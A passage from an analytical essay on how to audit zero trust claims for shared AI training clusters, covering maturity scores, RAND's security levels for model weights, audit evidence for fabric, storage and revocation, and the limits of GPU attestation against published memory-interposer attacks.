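The example cluster has a higher average than the second one even with the fabric included, but that ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The stages have an order, but nobody has measured the distances between them, and the step from Traditional to Initial may well be worth more than the step from Advanced to Optimal. If the operator numbers the stages 1, 4, 5 and 6 instead, their order stays the same, but the example cluster averages 4.4 and the second cluster 4.6, which reverses the ranking. Comparing the clusters by their lowest stage avoids this problem, because it is Traditional for the example cluster and Initial for the second one under any numbering that keeps the order.

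Averaging would be doubtful even if the distances between levels were equal, because it lets a high score on one pillar offset a low score on another. Sometimes that is fair, since a better login system makes an attacker less likely to get onto a node. But under "assume breach", the attacker already controls a node on the fabric and doesn't have to log in again.

A team that reports its lowest pillar score can still hide a weakness in the fabric if it averages the functions within each pillar. If six of the network functions are at 3 and segmentation is at 1, the pillar averages 2.7, which rounds to 3. The lowest score is also crude, because a cluster at Traditional in everything gets the same 1 as a cluster with one bad network. The operator should publish the score for every function and state which networks and machines each score covers.

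The lowest score in the first column was 3 because the team had never graded the fabric, so no way of combining the scores could have revealed its weakness. The first thing to check in a maturity report is therefore the inventory behind it. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends that data centers start from one of NIST's existing sets of security controls and document where those controls must be adapted or replaced with other measures for the accelerator fabric and the management network. An operator who has done this can at least show that someone examined both.

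### The case for maturity models as planning tools

CISA offers its model as a roadmap that lets agencies make "minor advancements toward optimization over time". The model is much easier to defend when used this way, because an organization with thousands of machines can't fix everything at once, and a scale with only two settings, zero trust or not, would give it no reason to make the first improvement. CMS's guide similarly describes a maturity model as one of many ways to get loose direction and measure progress, and it rejects the idea of a list of settings "that promise security through compliance".

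The models also help operators decide the order of work. The Defense Department's list records what comes before and after each activity, and NSA's Discovery phase puts the inventory first. Starting with an inventory would have helped the example cluster, because a team that begins by listing every network is less likely to forget the fastest one. Once the score of 1 is in the profile, it is the most useful number there, because the operator can use it to decide where to spend the next budget, perhaps on giving each job its own fabric label.

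The average becomes misleading when someone makes raising it the goal. The team could raise devices and data from 3 to 4, which may be cheaper than rebuilding the fabric's access rules. That would return the average to 3.2, where it was before anyone knew of the problem. The improvements would be real, but a project B node could still connect to all of project A's nodes.

### What GAO examined

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed this planning at 22 civilian agencies in *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (November 18, 2026). Almost all had zero trust plans, but 17 had not fully addressed the guidance from NIST and from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets. GAO made 40 recommendations to those 17. Thirteen agreed with theirs, and four neither agreed nor disagreed.

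GAO assessed plans and interviewed the officials responsible for them, and it is open about this method. This is a sensible way to find out whether agencies are organized for the work, but it cannot show that a running system refuses requests it should refuse. The five agencies with complete plans may not have stronger networks than the other 17.

The headline of FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026) describes complete plans as adopted measures. The article also says that good planning can give organizations confidence "that their security perimeters can be trusted", which is very nearly the idea that zero trust was meant to replace. If a specialist publication can mistake plans for adoption, so can a buyer reading an operator's summary of its own audit.

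OMB requires agencies to document the zero trust maturity of all their most valuable and highest-impact systems. FedScoop reports that 13 of the 22 agencies had done so fully, six partly and three not at all. GAO also recommends work on an earlier step. It wants the departments of Agriculture, Education and Energy, among others, to revise their plans so that they fully identify the "actors" in their computing environments. Leaving out actors is the same sort of gap as the forgotten fabric.

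The Department of Health and Human Services had tracked its progress with CISA's maturity model but had no central plan. Its officials argued that this suited a large department made up of many agencies. GAO disagreed and made six recommendations, starting with writing a plan for the whole department. So although GAO wants more maturity grades, it doesn't accept them as a substitute for deciding what to build.

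### When nobody has defined "done"

A count of finished activities also depends on people agreeing on what "finished" means. In April 2025, more than 100 people from across the US Air Force's technology staff took part in an eight-hour review of its progress toward the 91 target-level activities. The Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* lists "undefined criteria for completion" among the things that complicated progress, and says the zero trust office will set clear criteria.

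This was three years into the program, with two and a half years left before the deadline. Until criteria for completion exist, one unit may mark micro-segmentation as complete when it has bought the equipment and another when the equipment blocks traffic, and both count toward the total. The Air Force deserves some credit for publishing the problem, since commercial operators have the same problem and rarely have a reason to disclose it.

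In late 2026 the press reported a breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform, which it had built on a zero trust architecture. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) cites a source who said the intruders used a software flaw to reach the control plane. The Defense Department has not confirmed the attack. Cloud One's maturity scores, if it has any, are not public, so the episode can't show that a high score failed to prevent a breach.

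If the account is right, though, it suggests where to look more closely at a score. On the example cluster, the equivalent would be the scheduler and the management network, from which an attacker can override the other checks. Separating control, management and data traffic is one of the Defense Department's target-level activities, but it counts for only one point out of 91, the same as parsing logs.

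Kindervag told Bernstein, without referring to Cloud One, that many people treat zero trust as a checklist when it is a strategy. That fits the evidence from GAO and the Air Force well. He also said that if a system described as zero trust fails, "it's a policy failure in some part of the process". This claim is harder to accept, for the same reason that it is hard to accept blaming every break-in on a product. A completed checklist is stronger evidence when someone has checked its entries by attacking the system, as the Navy has done with the 152 activities.

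### A scale defined by the attacker

AI companies can use another scale, which starts from who might break in. RAND (2024), a research organization, built it to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and a checkpoint contains. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies and six national security officials. They sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill. Then they collected ways to steal weights, keeping a method if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. They listed 38 methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The researchers estimated how feasible each method would be for each category of attacker.

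From this they derived five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each with a benchmark of protective measures. According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, a system at SL1 can fend off amateurs, SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 is for an organization that a nation-state has made a priority target.

If a researcher on project B can copy project A's checkpoint over the overlooked fabric, the operator can hardly claim to withstand insiders, and an excellent login system doesn't make up for that. A tester can also use the claim to plan an attack, such as spending a month acting as a disloyal researcher, whereas a score of "Advanced in four pillars" doesn't suggest any particular attack.

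RAND's levels share the problem of averaging ordered scores, but at an earlier step. The feasibility scores behind them are rough, rounded averages of expert opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The levels also cover only the theft of weights, so they don't address an attacker who quietly corrupts project A's training data. RAND put that kind of harm outside the report's scope.

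Several groups have since extended the scale. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts it to research ideas, which are harder to guard because a thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. It covers 44 attack methods and has five levels of its own. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines the top level as security that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations". NIST's program for a July workshop (2026) listed a talk on the SL5 work as an overlay, a set of additions to existing security controls. It also listed a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework for AI data centers from CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards.

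The word "plausibly" in the SL5 definition is appropriate, because no one can test a system against a major power's full effort. A claim to SL5 will therefore always rest partly on judgment. Claims at the lower levels are easier to check, because a hired team can imitate a criminal gang or a dishonest employee fairly well.

A facility can also have a high security level without being zero trust. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 facilities for running trained models, with strictly partitioned systems and data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. The partitions divide the inside of the facility, but a diode at its edge is a perimeter, probably a better one than any firewall. An operator could stop nearly every outsider with such a diode and still let four projects share a fabric without any checks between them. A customer worried about the other three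 projects would need evidence about the fabric itself.

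## Audit evidence that separates zero trust from a relabeled perimeter

An auditor can examine any part of a cluster, including its fabric, by asking the operator, reading the settings, reviewing the logs or trying to get in. These methods produce evidence of very different strength, and a finding of "isolation verified" could rest on any of them.

### Five grades of evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest. Its examples all concern the claim that the storage servers protect project A's checkpoint.

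| Evidence | Example | NIST method | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The operator writes that the servers check every job's credential | Interview, or examine a document | The writer may be mistaken, or may be describing a plan |
| Configuration | An export of the servers' access rules | Examine | The rules may not apply to every route |
| Logs of real decisions | A week of storage requests, both allowed and refused | Examine | A request that bypasses the check leaves no entry |
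| Live trial | A project B node asks for a test file in project A's directory | Test | It covers one route on one day, and the operator's staff choose both |
| Trial repeated by outsiders | An independent team tries again from nodes it picks itself | Test | The team may overlook a route |

The methods come from Special Publication 800-53A, NIST's manual for assessing security controls. To examine is to read or observe something, and to interview is to question people about it. NIST's online glossary entry *Test* repeats the manual's definition of testing, which is to exercise something under set conditions "to compare actual with expected behavior", so the auditor has to write down the expected behavior beforehand. NIST's entry *assessment object* says assessors can apply these methods to specifications, mechanisms, activities and people. An access policy is a specification and a storage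 server is a mechanism, and only the server can refuse a request.

The order of strength reflects how much the auditor has to take on the operator's word, and it is not NIST's. A live trial is stronger evidence than a configuration export, but it covers only a handful of the 523,776 pairs of nodes on the example cluster, while an export can cover them all. It makes sense to use the configuration to find the routes that look weakest and then try those.

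A trial also needs a request that should succeed. If a project B node fails to open project A's test file, the servers may have refused the request, or they may have been down. The auditor can tell which by having a project A job try to open the same file a moment later.

A log with no refusals could come from a cluster where nobody made a request that should have been refused, or from one that never refuses anything. The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that writes security standards, tell auditors to confirm that logs cover both successes and failures, and that the provider logs all authorization decisions about the use of a model.

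Supercomputer operators may not have those logs. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a draft that adapts standard controls to supercomputers, gives the management zone the highest logging priority and the computing and storage zones the lowest, because logs from thousands of nodes can slow a system down. But an auditor would look in those two zones for evidence of a project B node reaching project A's data. A reasonable compromise is to log each decision (when a job starts, a connection opens, or a file opens) but not the transfers that follow.

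Operators can automate some trials. *Testable Controls and Security Capabilities for Continuous Monitoring* (Takamura and Licata, 2025) sets out a method for finding the controls that software can test repeatedly by comparing a system's actual state with its desired state. These tests are good for catching a rule that has disappeared overnight. But the operator defines the desired state, and if it allows any node to connect to any other, the cluster will still pass.

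### What to request for each part of the cluster

"Per request" in this table means a new access decision for each job, connection or file, not for each packet. This is allowed under NIST's third tenet, that access is granted per session.

| Part | Question | Record to request | Result under per-request enforcement | Result that reveals a perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job identity and scheduler | Can a project B researcher get onto a node that is running project A's job? | The scheduler's decisions for one day, and the credential one job received | Refusal, and a credential that names the job and expires with it | Any valid login works on any node, or jobs share a permanent account |
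| Shared storage | Do the servers refuse a node that has root but no project A credential? | The servers' own log of one checkpoint being read | Refusal, and a log entry that identifies the job | The servers believe whatever user number the node sends |
| Back-end fabric | Can a project B process connect to project A's nodes? | Two exports of the partition or label table, from days with different jobs | No connection, and a table that changes with the jobs | One group contains every node |
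| Management network | Can a GPU node reach a management interface? | The list of interfaces, the routes to them and the administrators' session log | No route, and a separate login for each administrator | Nodes can reach the interfaces, or administrators share one password |
| Outbound traffic | Can a job send data to a destination nobody approved? | The outbound rules and a day of refusals | Refusal by default, with approvals for each project | Anything inside may connect out |
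| Credential revocation | What still works after project A removes a researcher? | The time of removal, set against later entries in the other logs | New requests fail everywhere within a stated time | New logins fail but old sessions and keys still work |

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines cover much of the same ground, but an auditor could follow much of them by checking only paperwork. Their item on separating customers has seven steps. One is to check whether the provider periodically tests the separation, and the others cover policies, mechanisms, access controls, incident response, monitoring and staff training. The testing step lists several ways around the boundary, such as inference requests and the reuse of model files, but not the back-end fabric, so an auditor has to add it.

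### Jobs and storage

Under NIST's draft overlay, users may access only the nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them. An auditor can test this directly by having a project B researcher try to log in to one of project A's nodes, and then to one of their own nodes after the job there has ended. Both attempts should fail.

Login nodes also need checking because all projects share them. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) points out that users there may be able to see each other's commands and jobs, and use network ports that others have opened. A researcher who starts a small web service to watch a training run could expose the service to all four projects.

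Programs need their own identities, just as people do. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to check that the inventory of identities distinguishes human users, service accounts and AI agents, and that training pipelines use temporary credentials for sensitive data. The second check is more revealing, because if the auditor finds a key in project A's training script that worked last year and still works today, anyone who has ever copied the script can use it.

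Operators tend to cite the fact that users cannot log in to the storage servers, which NIST's draft does require, but this is little help if the servers leave permission checks to the GPU nodes. The log entry for a single checkpoint read can show whether they do. If it contains only the node's address and a user number that the node supplied, the server had no independent way to verify which user made the request.

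The other is that the file system encrypts its data. Guo and colleagues explain that encrypting the whole file system doesn't separate one user from another, because the system decrypts files for everyone it serves. Encrypting with a separate key for each user or group does, and even an administrator can't read the files without the key. They highly recommend such fine-grained access where possible. It still leaves a gap while a job is running, because the job's nodes need the key.

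### Why a memory key is not permission

On the back-end fabric, an *rkey* alone is not quite enough to access a program's memory. *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement* (2019) describes how a program groups its connections and memory regions into protection domains. A connection can reach a region only if both belong to the same domain, and the program also sets whether to allow reading, writing or both.

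These are real restrictions, but the program sets them itself, without the operator's policy engine. It is also convenient for a program to group many connections together. In the algorithm in *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement*, each process puts its connections to all the other processes in one protection domain, which is fine when they all belong to one job and trust one another.

Holding a key shows that the sender knows a number, but not which job the sender belongs to or whether that job may still read the data. Anyone who has the key can read the data. Authorization would require someone other than the key holder to decide that this particular job may read this particular memory now. If project A dismisses a researcher, the keys that the researcher's programs have issued stay valid until those programs withdraw them or stop.

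The number may not even be secret. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) warned that attackers could guess the keys, especially in storage systems that use a few large memory regions, but left the design of real attacks to others. Rothenberger and colleagues designed some in *ReDMArk* (2021) and showed that an attacker could inject packets into other machines' RDMA connections. Other researchers developed a set of defenses called Bedrock in response.

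*NeVerMore* (2022) then examined networked storage drives and found that most of the ReDMArk attacks did not carry over directly, because the storage software can refuse connections by address or demand authentication. This is good evidence that a check above the level of the memory key helps. But *NeVerMore* also reported new attacks, and weaknesses in how a connection manager common to production RDMA systems generates connection keys. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which presents a programmable network card, still described the built-in protections of RDMA over Ethernet as insufficient.

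This work shows why the statement "our fabric uses memory keys" is weak evidence of access control. It doesn't show that a particular cluster is open to attack today, since cards and drivers differ and vendors fix flaws.

Partitions work at an earlier point, by limiting which machines can exchange traffic at all. On InfiniBand, a common back-end fabric, a central manager gives each network port a list of partition keys. Despite the name, a partition key is a group number and not a secret. The receiving card drops a packet whose number isn't on its list, and the switches can be set to check as well. Slingshot's labels on Isambard-AI do much the same job. The auditor should ask whether the switches really do check, because someone with root on a node may be able to interfere with its card. (A card that the host cannot reconfigure is another answer to this problem.)

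Every InfiniBand port normally starts in one default partition, so an operator can truthfully say that the fabric "supports partitioning" even when all 1,024 nodes share that partition. This is why the table includes two exports from different dates. If the jobs changed between those dates and the partitions didn't, the partitions don't follow the jobs, though they may still follow the projects. With 256 nodes permanently assigned to project A, an attacker on one of them could reach 255 others, compared with 63 if each 64-node job had its own partition and 1,023 if there were only the default.

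NIST's draft allows an operator to scan one of several identical nodes for vulnerabilities, since the rest have the same software. A fabric trial from one node can't replace trials from the others, because identical nodes may be connected to switches with different settings.

### Management, outbound traffic and revocation

The management network is worth testing even if everything else looks good, because the switches and the scheduler get their settings from it. NIST's draft calls for an approved gateway and for administrators' routes that don't overlap with users' routes. The 2024 guide by Guo and colleagues describes a looser practice, in which administrators log in to the access zone and reach the management zone from there. An auditor should prefer separate routes, because if administrators and users start from the same login nodes, an attacker who controls one of those nodes can wait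 for an administrator to log in.

Outbound rules matter because a thief has to get the checkpoint out of the environment. Supercomputers move very large files, and Guo and colleagues write that the data transfer nodes often have no ordinary firewall in the path because it would slow transfers. They also warn that the proxies internal users rely on to fetch software need extra caution. NIST's draft suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic while the original goes through unimpeded, which is monitoring rather than enforcement. The auditor should also check whether approved destinations accept uploads, since a site that researchers use to download code may let them upload files too.

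The sources disagree most about revocation. The Cloud Security Alliance wants a process that immediately revokes access to sensitive model assets, and providers to disable or rotate service accounts they no longer need. In its draft, NIST advises against logging out users with running jobs and notes that the time before a user must authenticate again "is often set to infinity". Under that practice, a researcher who leaves project A on the first day of a three-week run could keep access to its nodes for 20 more days.

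Both positions are sensible, since NIST is concerned with the job and the Cloud Security Alliance with the person. An operator can satisfy both by transferring the job to another member of project A and refusing all requests from the departed researcher. The logs should then show that the researcher's requests stopped succeeding soon after the removal. Comparing those times works only if the machines' clocks agree, which the Cloud Security Alliance also asks auditors to check. Measuring the delay calls for a planned test.

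### Why 85 percent coverage can protect nothing

An operator may summarize all this as a coverage figure. Suppose the example cluster has 40 types of connection, such as researcher to login node or scheduler to GPU node, and 34 of them pass through an enforcement point. Coverage is then 34/40, or 85 percent.

The six exceptions are the GPU traffic between nodes, reads of training data, reads of checkpoints, writes of checkpoints, copying between storage servers, and backups. Suppose also that each node sends an average of 10 GB per second over the fabric. For 1,024 nodes this comes to about 885,000 TB a day. If the 34 checked types carry 100 TB a day between them, and the cluster stores 200 checkpoints, the same audit gives three very different figures:

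| What the operator counts | Covered | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection types | 34 | 40 | 85% |
| Data per day | 100 TB | about 885,000 TB | 0.01% |
| Checkpoints with no unchecked route to them | 0 | 200 | 0% |

Counting bytes is also misleading, because nearly all of them are intermediate results that GPUs exchange and then discard. A stolen 1 TB checkpoint would be about a millionth of the day's traffic. An operator who put checks only on the fabric could report more than 99 percent of bytes covered while leaving every checkpoint unprotected.

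The count of checkpoints is the most useful of the three because checkpoints are what an attacker would want to steal. If an operator fixed five of the six exceptions, 97.5 percent of connection types would be covered. But if the remaining exception was backups, and they contained every checkpoint, the last row would still be zero.

The operator can also easily inflate the figure for connection types. If it lists ten more kinds of web login separately, and all ten pass the login check, coverage rises to 44 out of 50, or 88 percent, with no change to the cluster. A buyer should ask for a list of the exceptions and what each can reach, and can then ignore the percentage.

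### Four verdicts

An auditor can give each part of the cluster one of four verdicts:

- **Enforced per request.** Something outside the requester's control makes a new decision for each job, connection or file, and a live trial from inside the cluster has ended in a refusal.
- **Declared enclave.** No such decision happens within a stated boundary, and the operator told customers so before they moved in.
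- **Relabeled perimeter.** The operator claims or implies that there are checks inside, and a request from inside succeeds without one.
- **Not shown.** The evidence is too weak to support any of the others.

A finding of "enforced per request" requires a live trial, because every weaker kind of evidence can look perfect on a cluster that never refuses a request. If the cluster holds valuable models, outsiders should repeat the trial. A finding of "relabeled perimeter" also requires more than a suspicious configuration, since another component might still refuse the request. One successful request from the wrong node is enough, provided that the operator had claimed it would be refused.

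"Not shown" will probably be the most common verdict, because operators have good reasons not to publish their internal settings. It doesn't imply that the operator did anything wrong, but a customer deciding where to put a model should still plan as though there were no check, and ask the operator for a test.

The verdicts, like maturity scores, shouldn't be averaged. An operator can call the whole cluster zero trust without qualification if all six parts are enforced per request. If five are enforced and there is a declared enclave on the fabric, the accurate description is "zero trust except for the fabric", which is still a strong claim.

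### The published design of Isambard

The paper on Isambard's access system by Alam and colleagues is a good subject for these criteria because few operators have published as much. Alam and colleagues, who built the system, describe the first phase of Isambard-AI in 2024, which had 168 combined processor and GPU chips.

It describes the entrance in detail. Users prove who they are through their universities, and a service in a public cloud, separate from the supercomputer, then issues short-lived credentials. A researcher gets a separate account on the machine for each project, so membership of one project doesn't give access to another. The roughly 20 administrators have separate accounts, hardware keys, and their own network and relay machine, and none of them has an account that works everywhere. People outside the Isambard team can use kill switches to cut off one user or close the entrance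 altogether.

The evidence is thinner for the inside:

| Part | What the 2024 paper documents | What it leaves unshown |
|---|---|---|
| Job identity and scheduler | A separate account for each user in each project | Whether each job gets a credential of its own |
| Shared storage | A separate storage zone | Whether the servers check jobs or believe the nodes |
| Back-end fabric | Isolated networks for computing | Separation between projects, which was "in progress" |
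| Management network | Separate accounts, network and relay machine | An attempt to reach it from a GPU node |
| Outbound traffic | Controlled routes for users coming in | Which destinations a running job may contact |
| Credential revocation | Expiring certificates and kill switches | What happens to a job that is already running |

By the standard above, all six parts are "not shown". This is a harsh result for a careful design, but it reflects the kind of evidence the paper provides. Alam and colleagues report that 45 trainees logged in and ran notebooks at the same time, which shows that the system admits authorized users, but they don't report any attempts at unauthorized access. An afternoon's trial might be enough to change the verdict for the management network, while the fabric and storage still needed engineering work.

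The paper also contains a statement that could mislead an auditor, though not through dishonesty. Alam and colleagues write that all data flowing through the design in their diagram "is encrypted", but later explain that encryption is not yet as widely adopted in high-performance networks and parallel file systems, and that encryption at the level of the supercomputer is in progress. An auditor who read only the first statement would record the fabric as encrypted.

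Some of the gaps have since narrowed. Watson and colleagues (2026) describe how Isambard-AI's fabric labels can separate jobs, which is configuration-level evidence. Alam and colleagues also planned an independent assessment against the Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of criteria from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Such an assessment would be most useful to a customer if it included trials on the fabric.

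### Do the checks cost too much speed?

Operators who leave the inside of a cluster unchecked usually cite speed. Zero trust doesn't require consulting a policy engine about every message, which would be too slow. A small RDMA transfer takes about 2 microseconds, so waiting 5 milliseconds for a decision before each one would make it about 2,500 times slower.

Checking connections, by contrast, adds little delay. Project A's job has 512 processes, which would make 130,816 connections if each connected to every other. At 5 milliseconds each, one after another, the decisions would take 11 minutes out of three weeks, or 0.04 percent. In practice the processes would connect in parallel, and the delay would be a few seconds. After that, the cards and switches can compare labels on each packet in hardware, with no further decision requests.

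The objection is stronger against encryption. NIST's draft says that encrypting traffic inside a supercomputer "may not be practical at this time", and offers private networks that outsiders can't reach as a substitute. It also says encryption should become feasible as hardware improves, which has partly happened. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) reports that many RDMA network cards now include hardware encryption, such as Google's PSP protocol, which works without involving the main processor. This removes a large source of overhead, but it doesn't establish how much encryption would slow a given training job.

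Guo and colleagues recommend measuring how much security tools reduce performance, and say that tools added later tend to slow a system more than measures built into its software. An operator who says that checks are too slow should be able to produce the training time with and without them. If the difference is 2 percent, some customers will accept it, and if it is 30 percent, an enclave may well be the better choice.

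### What an honest enclave has to disclose

NIST's guidance for supercomputers in effect describes an enclave. The draft treats all four zones as one unified component and classes connections between a job's processes as authorized internal connections. Once inside, a user can connect between nodes without a second factor. The draft also says storage should require "no additional authorization" after a user's initial access to the system. In context, that sentence is about logging in again, and ordinary file permissions presumably still apply, but an operator could quote it to defend a file system that trusts every node. Anyone relying on these passages should cite them from the final version, which Guo and colleagues published in May 2026.

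Following this guidance is a legitimate choice, but it doesn't make a cluster zero trust on the inside. The operator owes customers a description they can act on, covering the boundary, who shares the space, what an attacker with one node could reach, what the operator leaves unencrypted, how long access lasts after it is revoked, and who last tested the boundary. The Cloud Security Alliance already expects providers to document why they allow each service, protocol and port, so much of this material should exist.

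For the example cluster, the disclosure might read: "The enclave contains all 1,024 GPU nodes, the back-end fabric and the shared file system. Four projects use it. Anyone with root on one node can connect to the other 1,023 and may be able to read every checkpoint. We do not encrypt traffic inside the enclave. When a project removes a researcher, new logins fail within a minute, but the researcher's running jobs continue for up to three weeks. An outside firm tested the boundary in October but not the inside."

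Most sales departments would not want to publish that. But project A could read it and ask for its own 64-node enclave with separate storage, which the operator could probably provide by putting checks around those nodes without checking the traffic between them.

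## What hardware attestation and network-card enforcement prove

A separate enclave would protect project A from the other three projects but not from the operator, whose administrators can normally read a node's memory while a job runs. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts a program's memory so that even these administrators can't read it. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Attestation lets a remote user check that the TEE is real before sending it anything secret.

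NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* (2026) applies this to "AI factories", NVIDIA's name for data centers that build or run AI models. The design is for situations where three parties don't trust one another. The model's owner fears that the operator will copy the model, the operator fears that the customer's software is malicious, and the data's owner fears both of the others. Its main use is running a finished model on machines that the model's owner doesn't control, such as a hospital's own servers.

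### How a model gets its key

The model arrives encrypted. Kubernetes starts the software for running the model inside a small virtual machine with protected memory, and an agent there requests the model's key from an outside key service. The service replies with a nonce, a random number used once. The agent returns signed evidence that includes the nonce and describes the CPU, the GPU and the software. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are fingerprints of approved firmware and software. If they match and the policy allows it, the service sends the key into the virtual machine.

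NVIDIA's deployment guide, last updated in June 2026, has a chapter on this process. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* divides it into twelve steps, which an auditor can group into six:

| Step | What a genuine record lets the auditor conclude | Whom the auditor still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's owner signs the software, encrypts the model and writes the release policy | A stolen copy of the stored file is useless without the key | The owner, whose software could be malicious |
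| The software supplier and the operator register reference values | The verifier has something to compare the evidence with | Anyone who can add or change a value |
| The virtual machine starts and gathers CPU and GPU evidence | Someone with a genuine signing key produced the evidence after the nonce arrived | The chip makers, to keep those keys inside the chips |
| The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values | The reported firmware, software and settings match approved ones | The verification service |
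| The key service applies the policy and releases the key | This virtual machine met the policy at this moment | The key service's administrators |
| The software decrypts the model and starts answering requests | The operator's normal tools can't read the model in memory | The software, which could still leak the model |

Releasing the key is a real zero trust decision, because a component outside the host's control decides whether to grant access to one resource after checking the current state of the machine requesting it. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, the service by default refuses any client that has not presented valid evidence. This also helps with the storage problem on the example cluster, because a project B researcher with root could copy project A's encrypted model but not use it.

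But the decision happens only once, and after the release the model stays in the virtual machine's memory in readable form. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a case in which the model's owner disables the key, and the expected result is that decryption fails at startup. A service that is already running would presumably continue until someone restarts it.

### Who sets the reference values

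NVIDIA makes the GPU and, according to the *Introduction* to its reference-value service, generates the reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware. It also runs a cloud service that compares a GPU's evidence with those values and signs the result. Intel runs its own service for the CPU's evidence and describes the two services as "independent verifiers". They are independent of each other, but NVIDIA's service checks hardware that NVIDIA itself made.

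This is hard to avoid, since the maker knows best what its firmware should look like. But customers can rely less on the cloud service by making the comparison themselves. A page on the wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body, shows how anyone can download NVIDIA's reference values. Customers still have to trust those values and NVIDIA's chips.

The reference values for the rest of the system are a bigger worry. In NVIDIA's twelve steps, the platform operator helps register them, although the design is supposed to protect the model from that operator. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives ownership of the values to a separate "key-release authority". These descriptions are consistent only if the authority independently approves what the operator submits. Otherwise the operator could alter the virtual machine's software so that it copies the model, register the altered version as approved,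 pass every check, and receive the key.

Where the key service runs matters for the same reason. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has users record whether it runs inside or outside the cluster. If it runs inside and the cluster's administrators also control it, the operator is in effect deciding whether to trust itself.

Even a genuine match identifies the software without showing that it is safe. NVIDIA's threat model excludes malicious software from the AI model's owner, vulnerable code inside the virtual machine, and applications that log the data they receive. A match shows less about the safety of an AI agent, because the agent's behavior also depends on what it reads after the check.

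### What the design leaves to other controls

NVIDIA discloses several other exclusions. The operator can still delete the workload, block its network connection or refuse to run it. Connections between applications are outside the protected boundary, so the applications must set up their own secure channels. They must also arrange suitable storage. NVIDIA's *Network and Service Integration* lists rules that the surrounding platform should enforce, such as admitting only approved callers and denying broad internet access.

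These exclusions cover much of what an auditor has to examine on a cluster. Suppose project A and project B each run a confidential service on the example cluster. Both services pass attestation, and the operator can't read either one's memory. But Kubernetes lets programs connect to each other unless someone writes a rule against it. So even though attestation has worked as designed, project B's service can send requests to project A's, and can exploit it if it has a bug or answers any caller.

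On its own, NVIDIA's design supports a narrower claim than zero trust, that the operator's administrators can't read a particular model in memory with their normal tools. An operator who cites only the title of NVIDIA's post is claiming more than that. NVIDIA can fairly answer that it calls the design a zero trust "foundation" and tells operators to add network rules, and an operator who adds and tests those rules may end up with a zero trust cluster.

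A buyer can also learn little about training from this design. According to NVIDIA's architecture documentation, a virtual machine that uses several GPUs must receive all of the GPUs on the node, and direct transfers between PCI devices (cards plugged into the same machine) are unsupported. GPUDirect RDMA normally depends on such transfers, so project A's 64-node training job would probably lose its fastest path between GPUs and network cards. Successfully attesting a service on one node does not provide evidence about the back-end fabric.

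### Attacks on the signing keys

Attestation works only while the CPU's signing keys stay secret. In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on protected execution environments. All three used an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and its memory.

Jesse De Meulemeester and colleagues built a $50 device for Battering RAM, an attack on Intel and AMD servers with the older DDR4 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the device behaves normally during startup, passes all the trust checks and starts the attack later. The forum review *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap, another attack on DDR4 machines, needed less than $1,000 of hardware and under 45 minutes to obtain a key that could be used to forge evidence for Intel's SGX protection.

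*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to the newer DDR5 memory and is the attack that bears most directly on NVIDIA's design. The setup also cost under $1,000, using second-hand parts, where earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that the verification system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With such a key, they could sign evidence for a protected environment that didn't exist. They also presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software with no protection.

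An auditor who sees a valid signature and a fresh nonce could still be looking at evidence from an unprotected machine. The nonce stops an attacker from reusing an old response, but someone with the signing key can produce a new one.

TEE.fail and Battering RAM exploit the same weakness. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the processors' memory encryption produces the same output whenever the same data is written to the same address, until the key changes. Anyone who can watch or redirect the memory traffic can exploit this repetition. Intel's earlier protection for consumer machines produced a different output with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up on servers to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB, and that Intel says an update can't change the encryption engine.

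The chip makers do not promise that these products will stop physical attacks. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research does not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. SecurityWeek reported that Intel also pointed to an additional memory encryption feature in some Xeon processors that can help. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, and it gives the same answer to the work behind Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. NVIDIA also puts most physical attacks out of scope and says that the servers should be in physically secure data centers.

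This position is reasonable for many customers. AMD had published its limits beforehand, and installing an interposer requires physical access to the machine, which is much harder to get in a guarded data center. A customer who rents from a large cloud provider and worries about a rogue administrator working remotely still gets useful protection.

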